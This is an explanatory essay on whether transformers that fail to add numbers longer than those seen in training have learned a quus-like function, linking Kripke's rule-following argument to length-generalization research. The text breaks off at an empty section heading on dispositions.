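# Do neural networks that fail at longer sums compute quus instead of plus?

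## Kripke's quus and the problem of adding longer numbers

Quus, or quaddition, is an arithmetical function that the philosopher Saul Kripke made up for his book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It agrees with addition when both numbers are small and gives a different answer when they aren't. Kripke used it to ask what makes it true that someone who says "plus" means addition, and not some other function that matches addition on every sum they have done so far.

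Kripke's example has since come up in machine learning because transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, often fail in a similar way. A transformer trained on short sums will often get new short sums right and longer ones wrong. Researchers use the term "length generalization" for correct performance on inputs longer than any in training, and addition is a standard task for studying it.

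### The sceptic's question

Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Nothing hangs on the choice of 57. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so for everyone there is some size of number they have never reached, and Kripke picks a small one to keep the arithmetic easy. This person now meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5. Perhaps, the sceptic suggests, this person has always used "plus" to mean quus:

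$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum in this person's past had both numbers below 57, where plus and quus give the same answer, so those sums fit both functions equally well. Someone who had meant quus all along, and wanted to keep using the word the same way, should now answer 5.

The sceptic has no quarrel with arithmetic. 68 plus 57 is 125, 68 quus 57 is 5, and both sides accept this. They disagree about which function the word "plus" stood for. Nor is the problem one of poor memory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic lets the person have access to every fact about their past behaviour and their own mind, and then asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant plus. If someone in that ideal position still can't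 produce the fact, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one. Kripke grants that the quus hypothesis is "absolutely wild". But it isn't logically impossible, so if it is false, something about the person ought to make it false. And if nothing settled what they meant yesterday, nothing settles what they mean today, by "plus" or by any other word. (Kripke drew all this from his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, and presented it, in a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes, as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke".)

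Two obvious replies don't answer the sceptic. The first is that real people have added numbers much bigger than 57, but the sceptic can raise the threshold. The second is that the person learned a general rule, such as adding x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y more, and then counting the whole heap. But the sceptic can ask what fact shows that by "count" the person didn't mean "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the result is 5. The written method that children learn at school has the same problem. The University of Notre Dame's *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture slides on the argument, points out that any algorithm is stated in symbols, which are open to the same question. It adds that many people mean addition by "+" without being able to state an algorithm for it.

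A better reply appeals to dispositions, that is, to what a person would answer if asked, whether or not anyone ever asks. Even if nobody had put 68 + 57 to this person before, it was already true yesterday that they would have said 125. That looks like just the sort of fact the sceptic wanted. Kripke has three objections:

- Finitude: a person's dispositions give out at numbers too long to take in within a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to part from addition only there.
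- Error: some people have a settled disposition to make mistakes, such as the person who always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions fixed meaning then 28 would be the correct answer to what that person means by the question.
- Normativity: a disposition concerns what someone will answer, whereas meaning addition by "plus" has a bearing on what they ought to answer.

Philosophers have disputed all three.

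### How a transformer learns to add

A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary for each position it has to fill. It turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention can move information from the vector at one position to the vectors at others.

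The vocabulary for arithmetic can be tiny. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) used fifteen tokens: the ten digits, four symbols for operations, and a padding token that fills the unused places in shorter numbers. Such a network receives 535 as the three tokens 5, 3, 5, with no information that they form a quantity or that 5 is more than 3. It starts with random parameters and trains on sums with their correct answers. After each batch, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct digits more probable. Other researchers fine-tune a language model, which means they take one already trained on large amounts of text and continue its training on sums. In either case, what the network does with longer numbers results from the examples, its design and its starting parameters.

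The numbers 12 and 21 contain the same two tokens, so the network needs some signal of where each token stands, called the position encoding. In the simplest version, absolute position encoding, the network has one vector for each place in the sequence and adds it to the vector of whichever token stands there. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the network then has to learn the rules of addition separately for every place. If it has only seen digits in places one to five, it has not been trained on a digit in place six, however well it handles the others.

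A network's training range is the span of number lengths, counted in digits, in its training examples. Researchers test the network on new sums within that range and on sums with longer numbers. They usually score it by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) chose exact match because a score that gives credit for each digit can be misleadingly high when many of the places hold only padding. But exact match gives zero to both 126 and 5 as answers to 68 + 57, although 126 looks like a small mistake and 5 looks like quus. Researchers have to examine the wrong answers to distinguish the two.

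### Carries

The school method for adding starts at the right. For 68 + 57, the units column gives 8 + 7 = 15: write 5, carry 1. The tens column gives 6 + 5 + 1 = 12: write 2, carry 1. Nothing is left except the carried 1, so the answer is 125. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, divides the method into two tasks, adding the digits that share a column and carrying a one where necessary. In symbols, number the columns from the right, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$, and let $c_i$ be the carry coming into it, with $c_1 = 0$. Then the answer digit is

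$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

and the outgoing carry $c_{i+1}$ is 1 if $a_i + b_i + c_i \geq 10$ and 0 if not. A column can never total more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is never more than 1. The same two lines serve for numbers of any length.

Adding longer numbers is hard for a network because a carry in one column can cause a carry in the next. In 555 + 448, the units give 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens give 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds also give 10, and the answer is 1003. If the final 8 is changed to a 4, the units give 9, nothing carries, and the answer is 999. Changing one digit at the far right has changed every digit of the answer and the number of digits in it.

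*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sorts columns by the sum of their two digits. A column that totals 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and one that totals 8 or less never does. A column that totals exactly 9 sends a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. If that column also totals 9, the carry depends on the next column to the right, and so on to the end of the number. Any digit of the answer may therefore depend on every column to its right.

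When two random numbers below 100,000 are added, the units column rarely decides whether the answer begins with a sixth digit. It does so only when the other four columns, filled with leading zeros where necessary, each total 9. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the chance of this is one in 10,000, or about fifty cases in 500,000 random sums. A network could therefore do very well on random tests while handling long chains of carries badly. Quirke and colleagues found that their early models failed on long chains, and they added extra examples of them to the training data.

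People write the answer to a sum from right to left, so they have each carry ready when they need it. A language model normally writes from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit first, even though that digit may depend on carries from every column to its right. The units digit needs no carry. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) tracks the training error on five-digit sums separately for each digit of the answer, and reports that the error for the units digit falls much faster than the error for the rest.

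### Quus with a digit limit

Kripke's threshold of 57 is easy to replace with a limit on length. A number has at most $n$ digits when it is below $10^n$, so for any $n$ one can define

$$x \text{ quus}_n\ y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 10^n \text{ and } y < 10^n \\ \text{something else} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The "something else" can be 5, as in Kripke, but it can also look much more like a sum. For example, when $n$ is 5, three different functions could all match addition on numbers of up to five digits. The first returns 5 for anything longer. The second adds only the last five digits of each number. The third adds longer numbers column by column but drops the carry from the fifth column to the sixth.

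| Function | 34,812 and 91,405 | 734,812 and 291,405 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 126,217 | 1,026,217 |
| 5 for longer numbers | 126,217 | 5 |
| Adds only the last five digits | 126,217 | 126,217 |
| Loses the carry into column six | 126,217 | 926,217 |

No set of sums with at most five digits per number can distinguish these four functions, and it would be easy to add more such functions to the table. A function is quus-like if it agrees with addition on the examples seen and differs from it elsewhere.

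Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to neural networks, treating the finite training set like the person's past sums. On their view, a network that has learned the addition rule should keep adding correctly beyond the training range, because the rule is the same for any number of digits. If it has learned only regularities in its training examples, it should do well inside that range and fail outside it. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), a mathematical paper on functions on lists, also starts from quus and examines what it would mean to extend a pattern consistently from short lists to long ones.

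In Kripke's example, a person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125, and the sceptic claims only that no fact rules out their having meant quus, which would give 5. A network that fails at longer sums, by contrast, actually gives wrong answers. Researchers can collect these answers, retrain the network on other examples, or examine its internal workings to get evidence about what it computes. That evidence may not bear on Kripke's own question, which is about meaning.

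The other difference is how much of the range the examples cover. There are only 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and a person could have added them all. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on about 500,000 sums with numbers of one to five digits. The numbers from 0 to 99,999 form 100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion ordered pairs. Half a million examples cover at most 0.005% of them, or one pair in 20,000, and fewer if any examples repeat. So nearly all the sums *inside* the training range are new to the network too. Jelassi and colleagues drew the first number from a fixed list of 5,000 and the second from the whole range, which still left 95% of the possible pairs that could never come up in training.

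This means that a quus-like function can differ from addition even on numbers with fewer than six digits. For example, a function that gives the correct sum for each of the 500,000 pairs in Hu and colleagues' training data, and 5 for every other pair, fits that data perfectly. A network that gets fresh five-digit sums right has not learned that function, although its training examples were consistent with it. Something about how the network works and how it trains led it to learn, out of the countless functions that fit the examples, one that agrees with addition within the training range.

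Part of the explanation is probably that column addition has few distinct steps, however many sums there are. Hu and colleagues call the memorized facts on which a procedure rests, such as 2 + 7 = 9, its "unit rules". They count a network as reasoning by rule only if it needs a finite number of them and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. Column addition qualifies because a column has a hundred possible pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, which makes two hundred cases. With 500,000 random sums below 100,000, each case would come up 2,500 times on average in any given column after the first. Going from five digits to six adds no new cases, but it does add a column in which the network has never been given a digit.

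Suppose a network gets nearly all five-digit sums right, including the vast majority that were not in its training data, and gets most six-digit sums wrong. If it always picks its most probable answer, as the models did in Barman and colleagues' tests, it always gives the same response to the same question. Its responses therefore make up a function, and that function is not addition. But the same is true of a person who knows how to add and reliably gets lost in a sum forty digits long, and few people would say that this person had learned a function other than plus. Has the network that fails at six digits learned another function?

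## Three accounts of a network that fails on longer numbers

Researchers have offered three main answers. On the other-function account, the network has learned a different function that matches addition on short numbers. On the execution account, it has learned to add but makes mistakes when the numbers get long, much as people do. On the heuristics account, it has no general procedure for either plus or quus. Heuristics are learned shortcuts that give right answers only on some inputs, and together with remembered examples they may be enough for short sums. Several papers contain evidence that would fit two of these accounts.

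### Another function

Barman and colleagues make the fullest case for the other-function account. A language model learns words from how they are used in text. Barman and colleagues take this to be a working version of Wittgenstein's idea that use fixes meaning, and they think Kripke's argument shows what it lacks. A finite set of training examples, like a finite set of past sums, fits many rules. High scores on new sums, even somewhat longer ones, don't change this, because they only add to a finite record. A network that adds perfectly up to forty digits may still be computing a function that differs from addition at forty-one.

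So success never proves that a network has the rule, but they think failure can show that it doesn't. A network that has the rule should at worst lose accuracy gradually on longer sums, because of limits on memory, numerical precision or the representation of long inputs. They found a sharp drop instead. Models fine-tuned on sums as plain text scored 16% or less on numbers one or two digits longer than any in training, even when they scored well over 90% inside the training range. Models with extra structure for representing numbers or digit positions did better, but within four extra digits they too got most sums wrong. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest, in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, that networks that fail this way may rely on shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths, which is close to a description of quus with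 a digit limit.

Barman and colleagues consider several things besides the examples that might settle which function a network has learned, starting with dispositions. A trained network has a probability for every next token in every context it can take in, including contexts that nobody will ever try, and this looks like a disposition. They reply that the sceptic can ask what makes it a disposition to add and not to quadd. They also point out that probabilities estimated from short sums are reliable for longer ones only if the longer ones follow the same patterns, which the sceptic doesn't grant. This reply seems weaker for networks than for people, since anyone can run the network on a six-digit sum and see what it answers. The answer is often not the sum, but whether to call it a mistake remains open.

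Another candidate is inductive bias, meaning anything in a network's design or training that favours some ways of extending the examples over others. Barman and colleagues grant that transformers are Turing complete, which means that with suitable parameters (and idealized precision) they could carry out any computation, including addition. But this doesn't show that they can learn new rules from examples. And a researcher who builds in a bias towards the right rule has supplied something the examples didn't contain.

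The theory of learning in the limit offers a more technical reply to the sceptic. It studies learners that see an ever-growing sequence of cases and may revise their hypotheses. For example, a learner can start by assuming that every number in an endless list is positive, and give up that claim at the first negative number. It changes its mind at most once and ends up with the right answer either way, although if the claim is true it never finds out that it has finished. Perhaps a network could settle on plus in the same way. Barman and colleagues answer that this argument assumes that words keep a constant meaning as the list grows, which the sceptic disputes. They also cite an earlier formal result that a learner can't learn universal claims with one change of mind if it gives roughly equal probability to rival continuations outside its training data. A more mundane problem is that training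 on addition stops at some length, and after that no counterexample arrives to correct a wrong guess.

Kripke answered the sceptic by arguing that a community's practice of correcting its members makes some answers right and others wrong. Barman and colleagues think this helps a human speaker more than a network, because other people keep correcting the speaker, whereas a network's test answers are only checked against a benchmark, a record of past judgments about a fixed set of cases. And even where a practice makes 125 the correct answer, it doesn't explain what ability produces that answer.

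These replies concern what could make an extension correct. The claim about actual networks rests on the sudden drop in accuracy, and it is less secure because a performance problem can also be sudden. With absolute position encoding, the untrained vector for place six may ruin the answer by itself, however well the network has learned to carry. Barman and colleagues concede much of this. They write that testing on longer numbers tests both whether the network can represent the longer numeral and whether it can apply addition to it, and their experiments don't fully separate the two.

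### Addition, badly executed

Linguists have faced a similar puzzle. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English, but hardly anyone can follow it. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky say that the grammar sets no limit on such nesting and that the reader's memory fails. An alternative is that English grammar allows only a level or two of nesting, which would make it a sort of grammatical quus. As *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) explains, the memory account also explains why the sentences get gradually worse with each level of nesting and why they get easier when a pronoun replaces the innermost noun.

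Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". On the execution account, a network that fails on six-digit numbers has the competence to add but fails in performance.

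Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a language model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. A nervous student may fail an exam on material that she knows. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists Millière and Rathkopf's candidates for what might play the same part as nerves in a language model: extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model. For addition, an extra demand might be finding the digits that belong to the same column. A limit on computation might be the fixed number of layers that a long chain of carries has to pass through.

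McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, hypothesized that transformers have trouble representing which column a digit belongs to, and that this is a bigger hurdle than the adding itself. They note that people begin long addition by lining up digits of the same significance, and they observed that ordinary transformers struggle to learn addition even with millions of examples and with the units digit written first. To address this, they designed a position encoding, called Abacus, that gives all digits of the same significance the same position vector. Networks trained with it on numbers of up to 20 digits got as many as 99% of 100-digit sums right. The encoding contains no information about carrying, so the networks must have learned to carry from the short sums.

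This is strong evidence that short sums can teach a transformer to carry at any of those lengths, but weaker evidence about the networks that fail. McLeish and colleagues trained new networks with a different encoding rather than removing an obstacle from a failing one. A network trained without that encoding may have learned something else from the start.

The strongest recent argument for the execution account comes from a different kind of task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution alone by giving language models the plan and all the facts they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one word and had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth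 turn even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

A small error rate is enough to cause some decline of this sort. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it gets $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. The number of steps it can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to $s$ is then

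$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model is 99% accurate at every step, its chance of a perfect run drops to one half after about 69 steps; at 99.9%, this takes about 693. But the tested models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns and found that models made more new mistakes when the record contained more errors. Even when the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start.

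Sinha and colleagues conclude that failure on a long task shouldn't be mistaken for an inability to reason. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, also traces many failures to execution, and reports that isolating the steps from one another improves reliability more than shortening the text a model works from. Hu and colleagues trained models to follow written rules for addition. The models always chose the right rule for the next step, but occasionally removed two digits from a list when the rule called for one. Hu and colleagues compare this to a person miscopying a digit in a long sum.

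Still, compounding slips can't by themselves produce a sudden drop in accuracy. If a network gets each column right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will get 95% of five-digit sums right, 94% of six-digit sums, and 82% of twenty-digit sums. A network that falls from 95% to nearly nothing with one more digit must be doing much worse per column than before. The execution account can explain that only if there is a specific breakdown at the edge of the training range, such as the trouble with columns that McLeish and colleagues identified.

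*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* argues that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models, at least not in the form found in humans. A person who can't follow a nested sentence at first can work it out with pencil, paper and more time. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change what a language model does with the sentence. For arithmetic, there is now some reason to think it would. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer at once, whereas R1, the version that writes out its reasoning first, managed over 100.

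The account could also excuse any wrong answer as a slip by a system that "really" knows how to add, so it would help to have some sign of competence other than right answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one from a test of whether models grasp that people can have false beliefs. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the correct completion a higher probability than the alternatives. But the same kind of evidence should be required for people and networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against ignoring people's mistakes when judging what they know while expecting near-perfect scores from a network. It adds that the gap between human competence and performance may be smaller than linguists have assumed, in which case people's errors should count against them too.

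### Heuristics and remembered cases

Good performance can also mislead. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of Maha, who finds her way by a rule about right turns. She arrives as reliably as someone who knows the city, until a road is blocked or she has to find her way somewhere else. On the heuristics account, a network's success on short sums is like Maha's, so its failure on longer ones needs no special explanation.

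Hu and colleagues give the account its clearest definitions. A network reasons from cases if its success on a sum depends on having trained on similar sums. It reasons by rule if it would have succeeded without them, provided its training covered what the rule requires. These definitions concern how the network's answers change when researchers remove training examples, so they don't imply that a case-based network looks anything up.

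Both kinds of reasoning involve some memorization. Column addition uses unit rules such as 2 + 7 = 9, but a network that gets 42 + 57 right only because it trained on that sum is also using a unit rule, the whole sum. Hu and colleagues therefore require unit rules that are easy for a training set to cover as well as finite in number. A finite number alone wouldn't separate the two kinds of reasoning on a bounded range, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and a network could memorize them all.

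The definition separates rules from cases but doesn't separate plus from quus. A network that added column by column and always lost the carry into the sixth column would need hardly any more unit rules than one that added correctly, and five-digit examples would cover nearly all of them. By Hu and colleagues' standard, it would be reasoning by rule even though its rule wasn't addition.

They think actual networks rely on cases because, when they removed a block of neighbouring sums from the training data, accuracy fell in the middle of the block. They infer that such networks naturally can't generalize to longer numbers. If a network needs nearby examples, it has none for a six-digit sum when its training set stops at five digits.

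Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, have a more detailed proposal about what a network matches. They describe a calculation as a graph, with a node for each intermediate value and arrows showing which values go into which. To multiply 7 by 49, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6, works out 7 × 4 = 28, and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes 343. Longer multiplications have bigger graphs that contain many pieces of smaller ones. Dziri and colleagues propose that transformers solve such problems by "linearized subgraph matching", which means matching pieces of the calculation, written out as a sequence, to pieces that occurred in training, without a systematic method for the whole.

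To test this, they counted how often each step in a model's calculation, together with everything that led up to it, occurred in the training data. These pieces of calculation occurred significantly more often for problems the models got right than for problems they got wrong. Models also often reached correct answers through incorrect working. When a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the steps. Such errors should have been rare among correct answers if the steps had produced the answers.

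The tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They didn't include addition, though *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats carrying as a special case of the same difficulty. The main finding is a correlation, and Dziri and colleagues say only that pattern matching may be the cause. A network that had learned a rule might also be more reliable on the pieces that appeared most often in its training.

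Some of Dziri and colleagues' other evidence fits the execution account equally well. They distinguish local errors, where a model gets a step wrong on correct inputs, from propagation errors, where it does the step correctly on inputs that are already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, which they take to mean that models can do single steps but can't put them together. But someone who makes one slip early in a long multiplication and does everything else properly will also produce one local error and many propagation errors. They also prove that if each step has some independent chance of going wrong, the chance of a right answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. As they say, this holds for any system that estimates the steps well but imperfectly, so it would also hold for one that had learned the rule but sometimes made mistakes.

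It is harder for the heuristics account to explain how a network can get almost all the sums in a five-digit training range right when nearly all of them are new to it. Memorized answers can't explain this, so the shortcuts must combine into something that works for billions of unseen sums. The account is then hard to distinguish from the other-function account, because the network's answers make up a quus-like function by definition, whatever mechanism produces them. Barman and colleagues regard findings about heuristics as consistent with their own view. The two accounts differ only if "another function" also means that a single procedure produces both the right answers to short sums and the wrong answers to long ones.

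### What would tell the accounts apart

A network's errors may help distinguish two of the accounts. A slip is an occasional failure to carry out a procedure, while a bug is a stable wrong procedure that produces predictable errors, like those of Kripke's person who always forgets to carry. The other-function account predicts bugs, and the execution account, in its simplest form, predicts slips. Repeating a sum is a poor way to tell them apart in a network. A person who slips today will probably get the same sum right tomorrow, but a network that always picks its most probable answer will make the same mistake every time. A better test is whether a short rule derived from one batch of wrong answers predicts the network's wrong answers to new sums.

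Even that test may leave the choice open. Suppose a network adds only the last five digits of each number, so it answers 126,217 when given 734,812 and 291,405. One can describe it as having learned a quus-like function, or equally as correctly adding whatever digits reach the adding step but losing the leading ones on the way. Both descriptions predict the same answers, but they differ on whether picking out the digits is part of the procedure or a condition for carrying it out.

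Failures inside the training range mostly test the heuristics account, which predicts them wherever similar examples are missing, even for small numbers in the middle of the range. Quus with a digit limit predicts no failures inside the range. The execution account predicts a few, mainly on sums that need the most computation, such as those with long chains of carries. Long chains are also rare in random training data, so the early models of Quirke and colleagues that failed on them could have seen too few examples or lacked the capacity to handle them.

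People also interpret the successful fixes in opposite ways. McLeish and colleagues think a better position encoding removes an obstacle and reveals the network's ability to add. Barman and colleagues reply that the encoding is an inductive bias that largely determines how the network extends its examples. A successful fix is therefore no objection to their argument, since it adds structure that finite use didn't contain. Both readings have some merit. The encoding doesn't teach the network to carry. But plus and a function such as $\text{quus}_5$ differ in whether the sixth column works like the fifth, and an encoding that encourages a network to treat all columns alike probably favours plus there.

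The remaining evidence is in the network's internal computations. Yuanshan Li (2025), in the blog essay *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, observes that teachers judge a child's grasp of multiplication by the working as well as the score, and forgive a few errors if the method is right. The steps that a language model writes out can't be relied on in quite the same way, because they are more output and may not reflect how it reached its answer. If researchers looked inside the network and found a carrying mechanism that worked in every trained column but received the wrong digits in the next one, that would favour the execution account. If the mechanism received the right digits but treated them differently because of their column, that would look much more like quus. If there were no such mechanism, only many small detectors that each help with some sums, that would favour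 the heuristics account.

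## Whether these failures bear on Kripke's sceptical question

A philosopher could object that these failures have no bearing on Kripke's question. His sceptic asks what makes 125 the answer that fits what someone meant by "plus", not what they will say next. The sceptic could ask the same question about a network that got every sum right at every length anyone could test, and its perfect record wouldn't help to answer it. So the problem doesn't arise from a wrong answer at 21 digits.

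The objection is right about what the sceptic is asking, and some people who apply Kripke to language models accept it. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that mathematicians can't rely on a language model's proofs in the way they rely on each other's. A model extrapolates from finitely many examples, so it may have picked up a quus-like function that no test has exposed yet. Tanswell and Berg treat this as a problem about knowledge, not about what makes one use of a symbol correct. They assume that language models don't follow rules. Their example is a random number generator that happens to produce 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The output accords with the rule "add 2", although the generator isn't following any rule. Similarly, one can ask whether a network's answers accord with addition without asking whether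 it means anything by "+".

### Sums already answered

Kripke's sceptic questions old cases as well as new ones, though talk of a training range also encourages readers to think that only new cases are in doubt. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, argues that old cases are just as problematic. ("Kripkenstein" is the usual nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him.) Kripke introduces 68 + 57 as a sum that the person has never encountered, but he says in a footnote that the argument doesn't depend on this. Even if someone had thought about every sum in advance and had told herself to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, the sceptic could still ask what she meant by that instruction.

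Guardo's main example is a function that changes over time. Let x *grus* y be x + y in the past and 5 from now on. Suppose someone has answered 56 + 56 with 112 many times. If "+" means grus, she should now answer 5. Her past answers fit plus and grus equally well, and they would still do so if she had somehow worked through every sum.

Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5. This isn't so far-fetched for language models, because their answers can depend on all the text before the sum. A correct answer in one place therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer elsewhere. If the model picks at random among the more probable tokens, the answer can change even when the text is the same. Length is only one way a test can differ from training, and it has no special role in Kripke's argument.

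Guardo uses grus against the view that dispositions fix meaning. Imagine a community that has answered every possible sum, so that its members have displayed all their dispositions to add. The record still fits both plus and grus. Guardo argues that if displaying the dispositions doesn't decide between the two functions, merely having them can't either. A defender might say that dispositions concern times as well as sums, so that people are disposed *now* to answer 125 if asked next year. Guardo doubts that our dispositions have this much structure, and thinks that if they do, they must involve some representation of next year. The sceptic can then ask what makes it represent that year and not another.

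This last step looks doubtful. A fragile glass, if unchanged, would break if dropped next Tuesday, and it doesn't need to represent Tuesday for that to be true. A network with fixed parameters, no clock among its inputs and no random choices will answer 125 next year just as it does today. That seems enough to distinguish plus from grus as descriptions of what it will answer, but it doesn't settle which answer will be right. The sceptic can still say that the network means grus and will get every sum wrong from now on.

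### What the failures add

A finite record of sums fits more than one function, which is elementary mathematics and needed no experiments. The experiments add actual learners that continue the same kind of record in different ways, as the models in Barman and colleagues' tests did, so the alternative continuation is no longer only a philosopher's invention.

A quus-like hypothesis is absurd when applied to a person, and the sceptic doesn't believe it either, but when applied to a network it is an ordinary empirical hypothesis that may well be true. Tanswell and Berg think this difference is important. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience tells us that they rarely draw deviant lessons from the same examples and that we can easily correct them when they do. We have no such grounds for confidence about language models, which Tanswell and Berg compare to an alien intelligence.

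Part of their case is that models respond in strange and arbitrary ways, and this part weakens as models improve. They would reply that a good record only makes a deviation improbable. They compare this to the Miller–Rabin test, which can make it as probable as one likes that a large number is prime but never proves it.

Networks are also useful to philosophers because researchers can collect nearly all the facts the sceptic allows about a small network, which nobody could do in practice for a person. They have all the training examples and all the parameters, and they can run the network on any sum it can take in. If some fact about the network made "+" mean addition for it, that fact would probably be among the ones they can examine. We can therefore test the philosophers' most popular candidate, dispositions, on a network that fails at 21 digits.

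### Numbers too long to add

Kripke's finitude objection was that a person has no dispositions for adding numbers above some size, so the dispositions they do have also fit a version of quaddition that differs from addition only above that size. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, points out that the number of dispositions isn't the issue, because someone could have infinitely many dispositions involving "+" and still have none that cover sums of huge numbers.

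Every physical adder, including a person, fails once the numbers are long enough. Tanswell and Berg report that, when they were writing, Google's calculator gave 0 instead of 1 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998. They attribute this to the way it stores large numbers. Few people would conclude that its minus sign stands for something other than subtraction. If failing at some length showed that an adder didn't mean plus, nobody would mean plus. So a network's failure at 21 digits can't by itself show that it doesn't mean plus.

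The philosopher Simon Blackburn tried to answer the finitude objection by extending dispositions to cases no one could ever observe. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there, and perhaps a person is disposed in the same sense to add numbers too large for her to work with. Paul Boghossian replied that the two cases are different, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The glass could be the same on Alpha Centauri as it is here, but the person would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean that she has the ability to be world champion as she is.

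The person in this debate has no disposition to answer a sum too long to finish in her lifetime. A network that fails at 21 digits is in a different position. It produces an answer to any sum that fits into its input, so it does have a disposition to answer the 21-digit sum, and the answer is wrong. (Some numbers are inaccessible to the network too, namely those too long for its input, but 21 digits may be well within that limit.) The point that everyone fails somewhere is therefore a weaker defence of the view that the network means plus than it seems. Anyone who holds that view has to say that the network's 21-digit answers are mistakes, and this brings in Kripke's objection about error.

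### Malfunctions

Before we can say that Kripke's person who always forgets to carry is making mistakes, we have to know which function she meant, and we were supposed to learn that from her dispositions.

Kripke similarly argues that pointing to a machine that embodies the addition function doesn't answer the sceptic. "Machine" could mean the program or the physical object. The program consists of symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret. The physical object can handle only finitely many inputs, and it can also break down. If a wire melts or a gear slips, the machine may produce a number that isn't the sum. Kripke says the machine's physical properties don't settle whether this is a malfunction, because that depends on what the designer intended. A designer with unusual purposes might have wanted the gear to slip at exactly that moment, in which case the machine worked perfectly.

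Whether a network has failed at a longer sum can depend on which function its trainer wanted it to compute. Suppose that Ann and Ben train identical networks, with the same starting parameters and the same five-digit sums in the same order. Ann wants a network that adds, and Ben wants one that adds only the last five digits of each number. The training sums are correct examples of both functions, and the networks end up with the same parameters. Given 734,812 and 291,405, both answer 126,217. Ann reports that her network failed to generalize, while Ben reports that his succeeded.

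Almost all researchers who train networks on sums are in Ann's position, so it makes sense for them to score 126,217 as an error. But that standard comes from what the researchers wanted, much as it does with a calculator. Appealing to it only moves Kripke's problem from the network to the researcher, because the sceptic can then ask what made it true that Ann meant addition and not Ben's function.

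This is a problem for the execution account, which seems to assume what it should establish. A more careful version would claim that the same mechanism handles every column and that on long sums it receives digits from the wrong places. Ann and Ben could both test and accept this causal claim. It can explain the answer 126,217, but it gives Ben no reason to call that answer a mistake.

### Dispositions built from single steps

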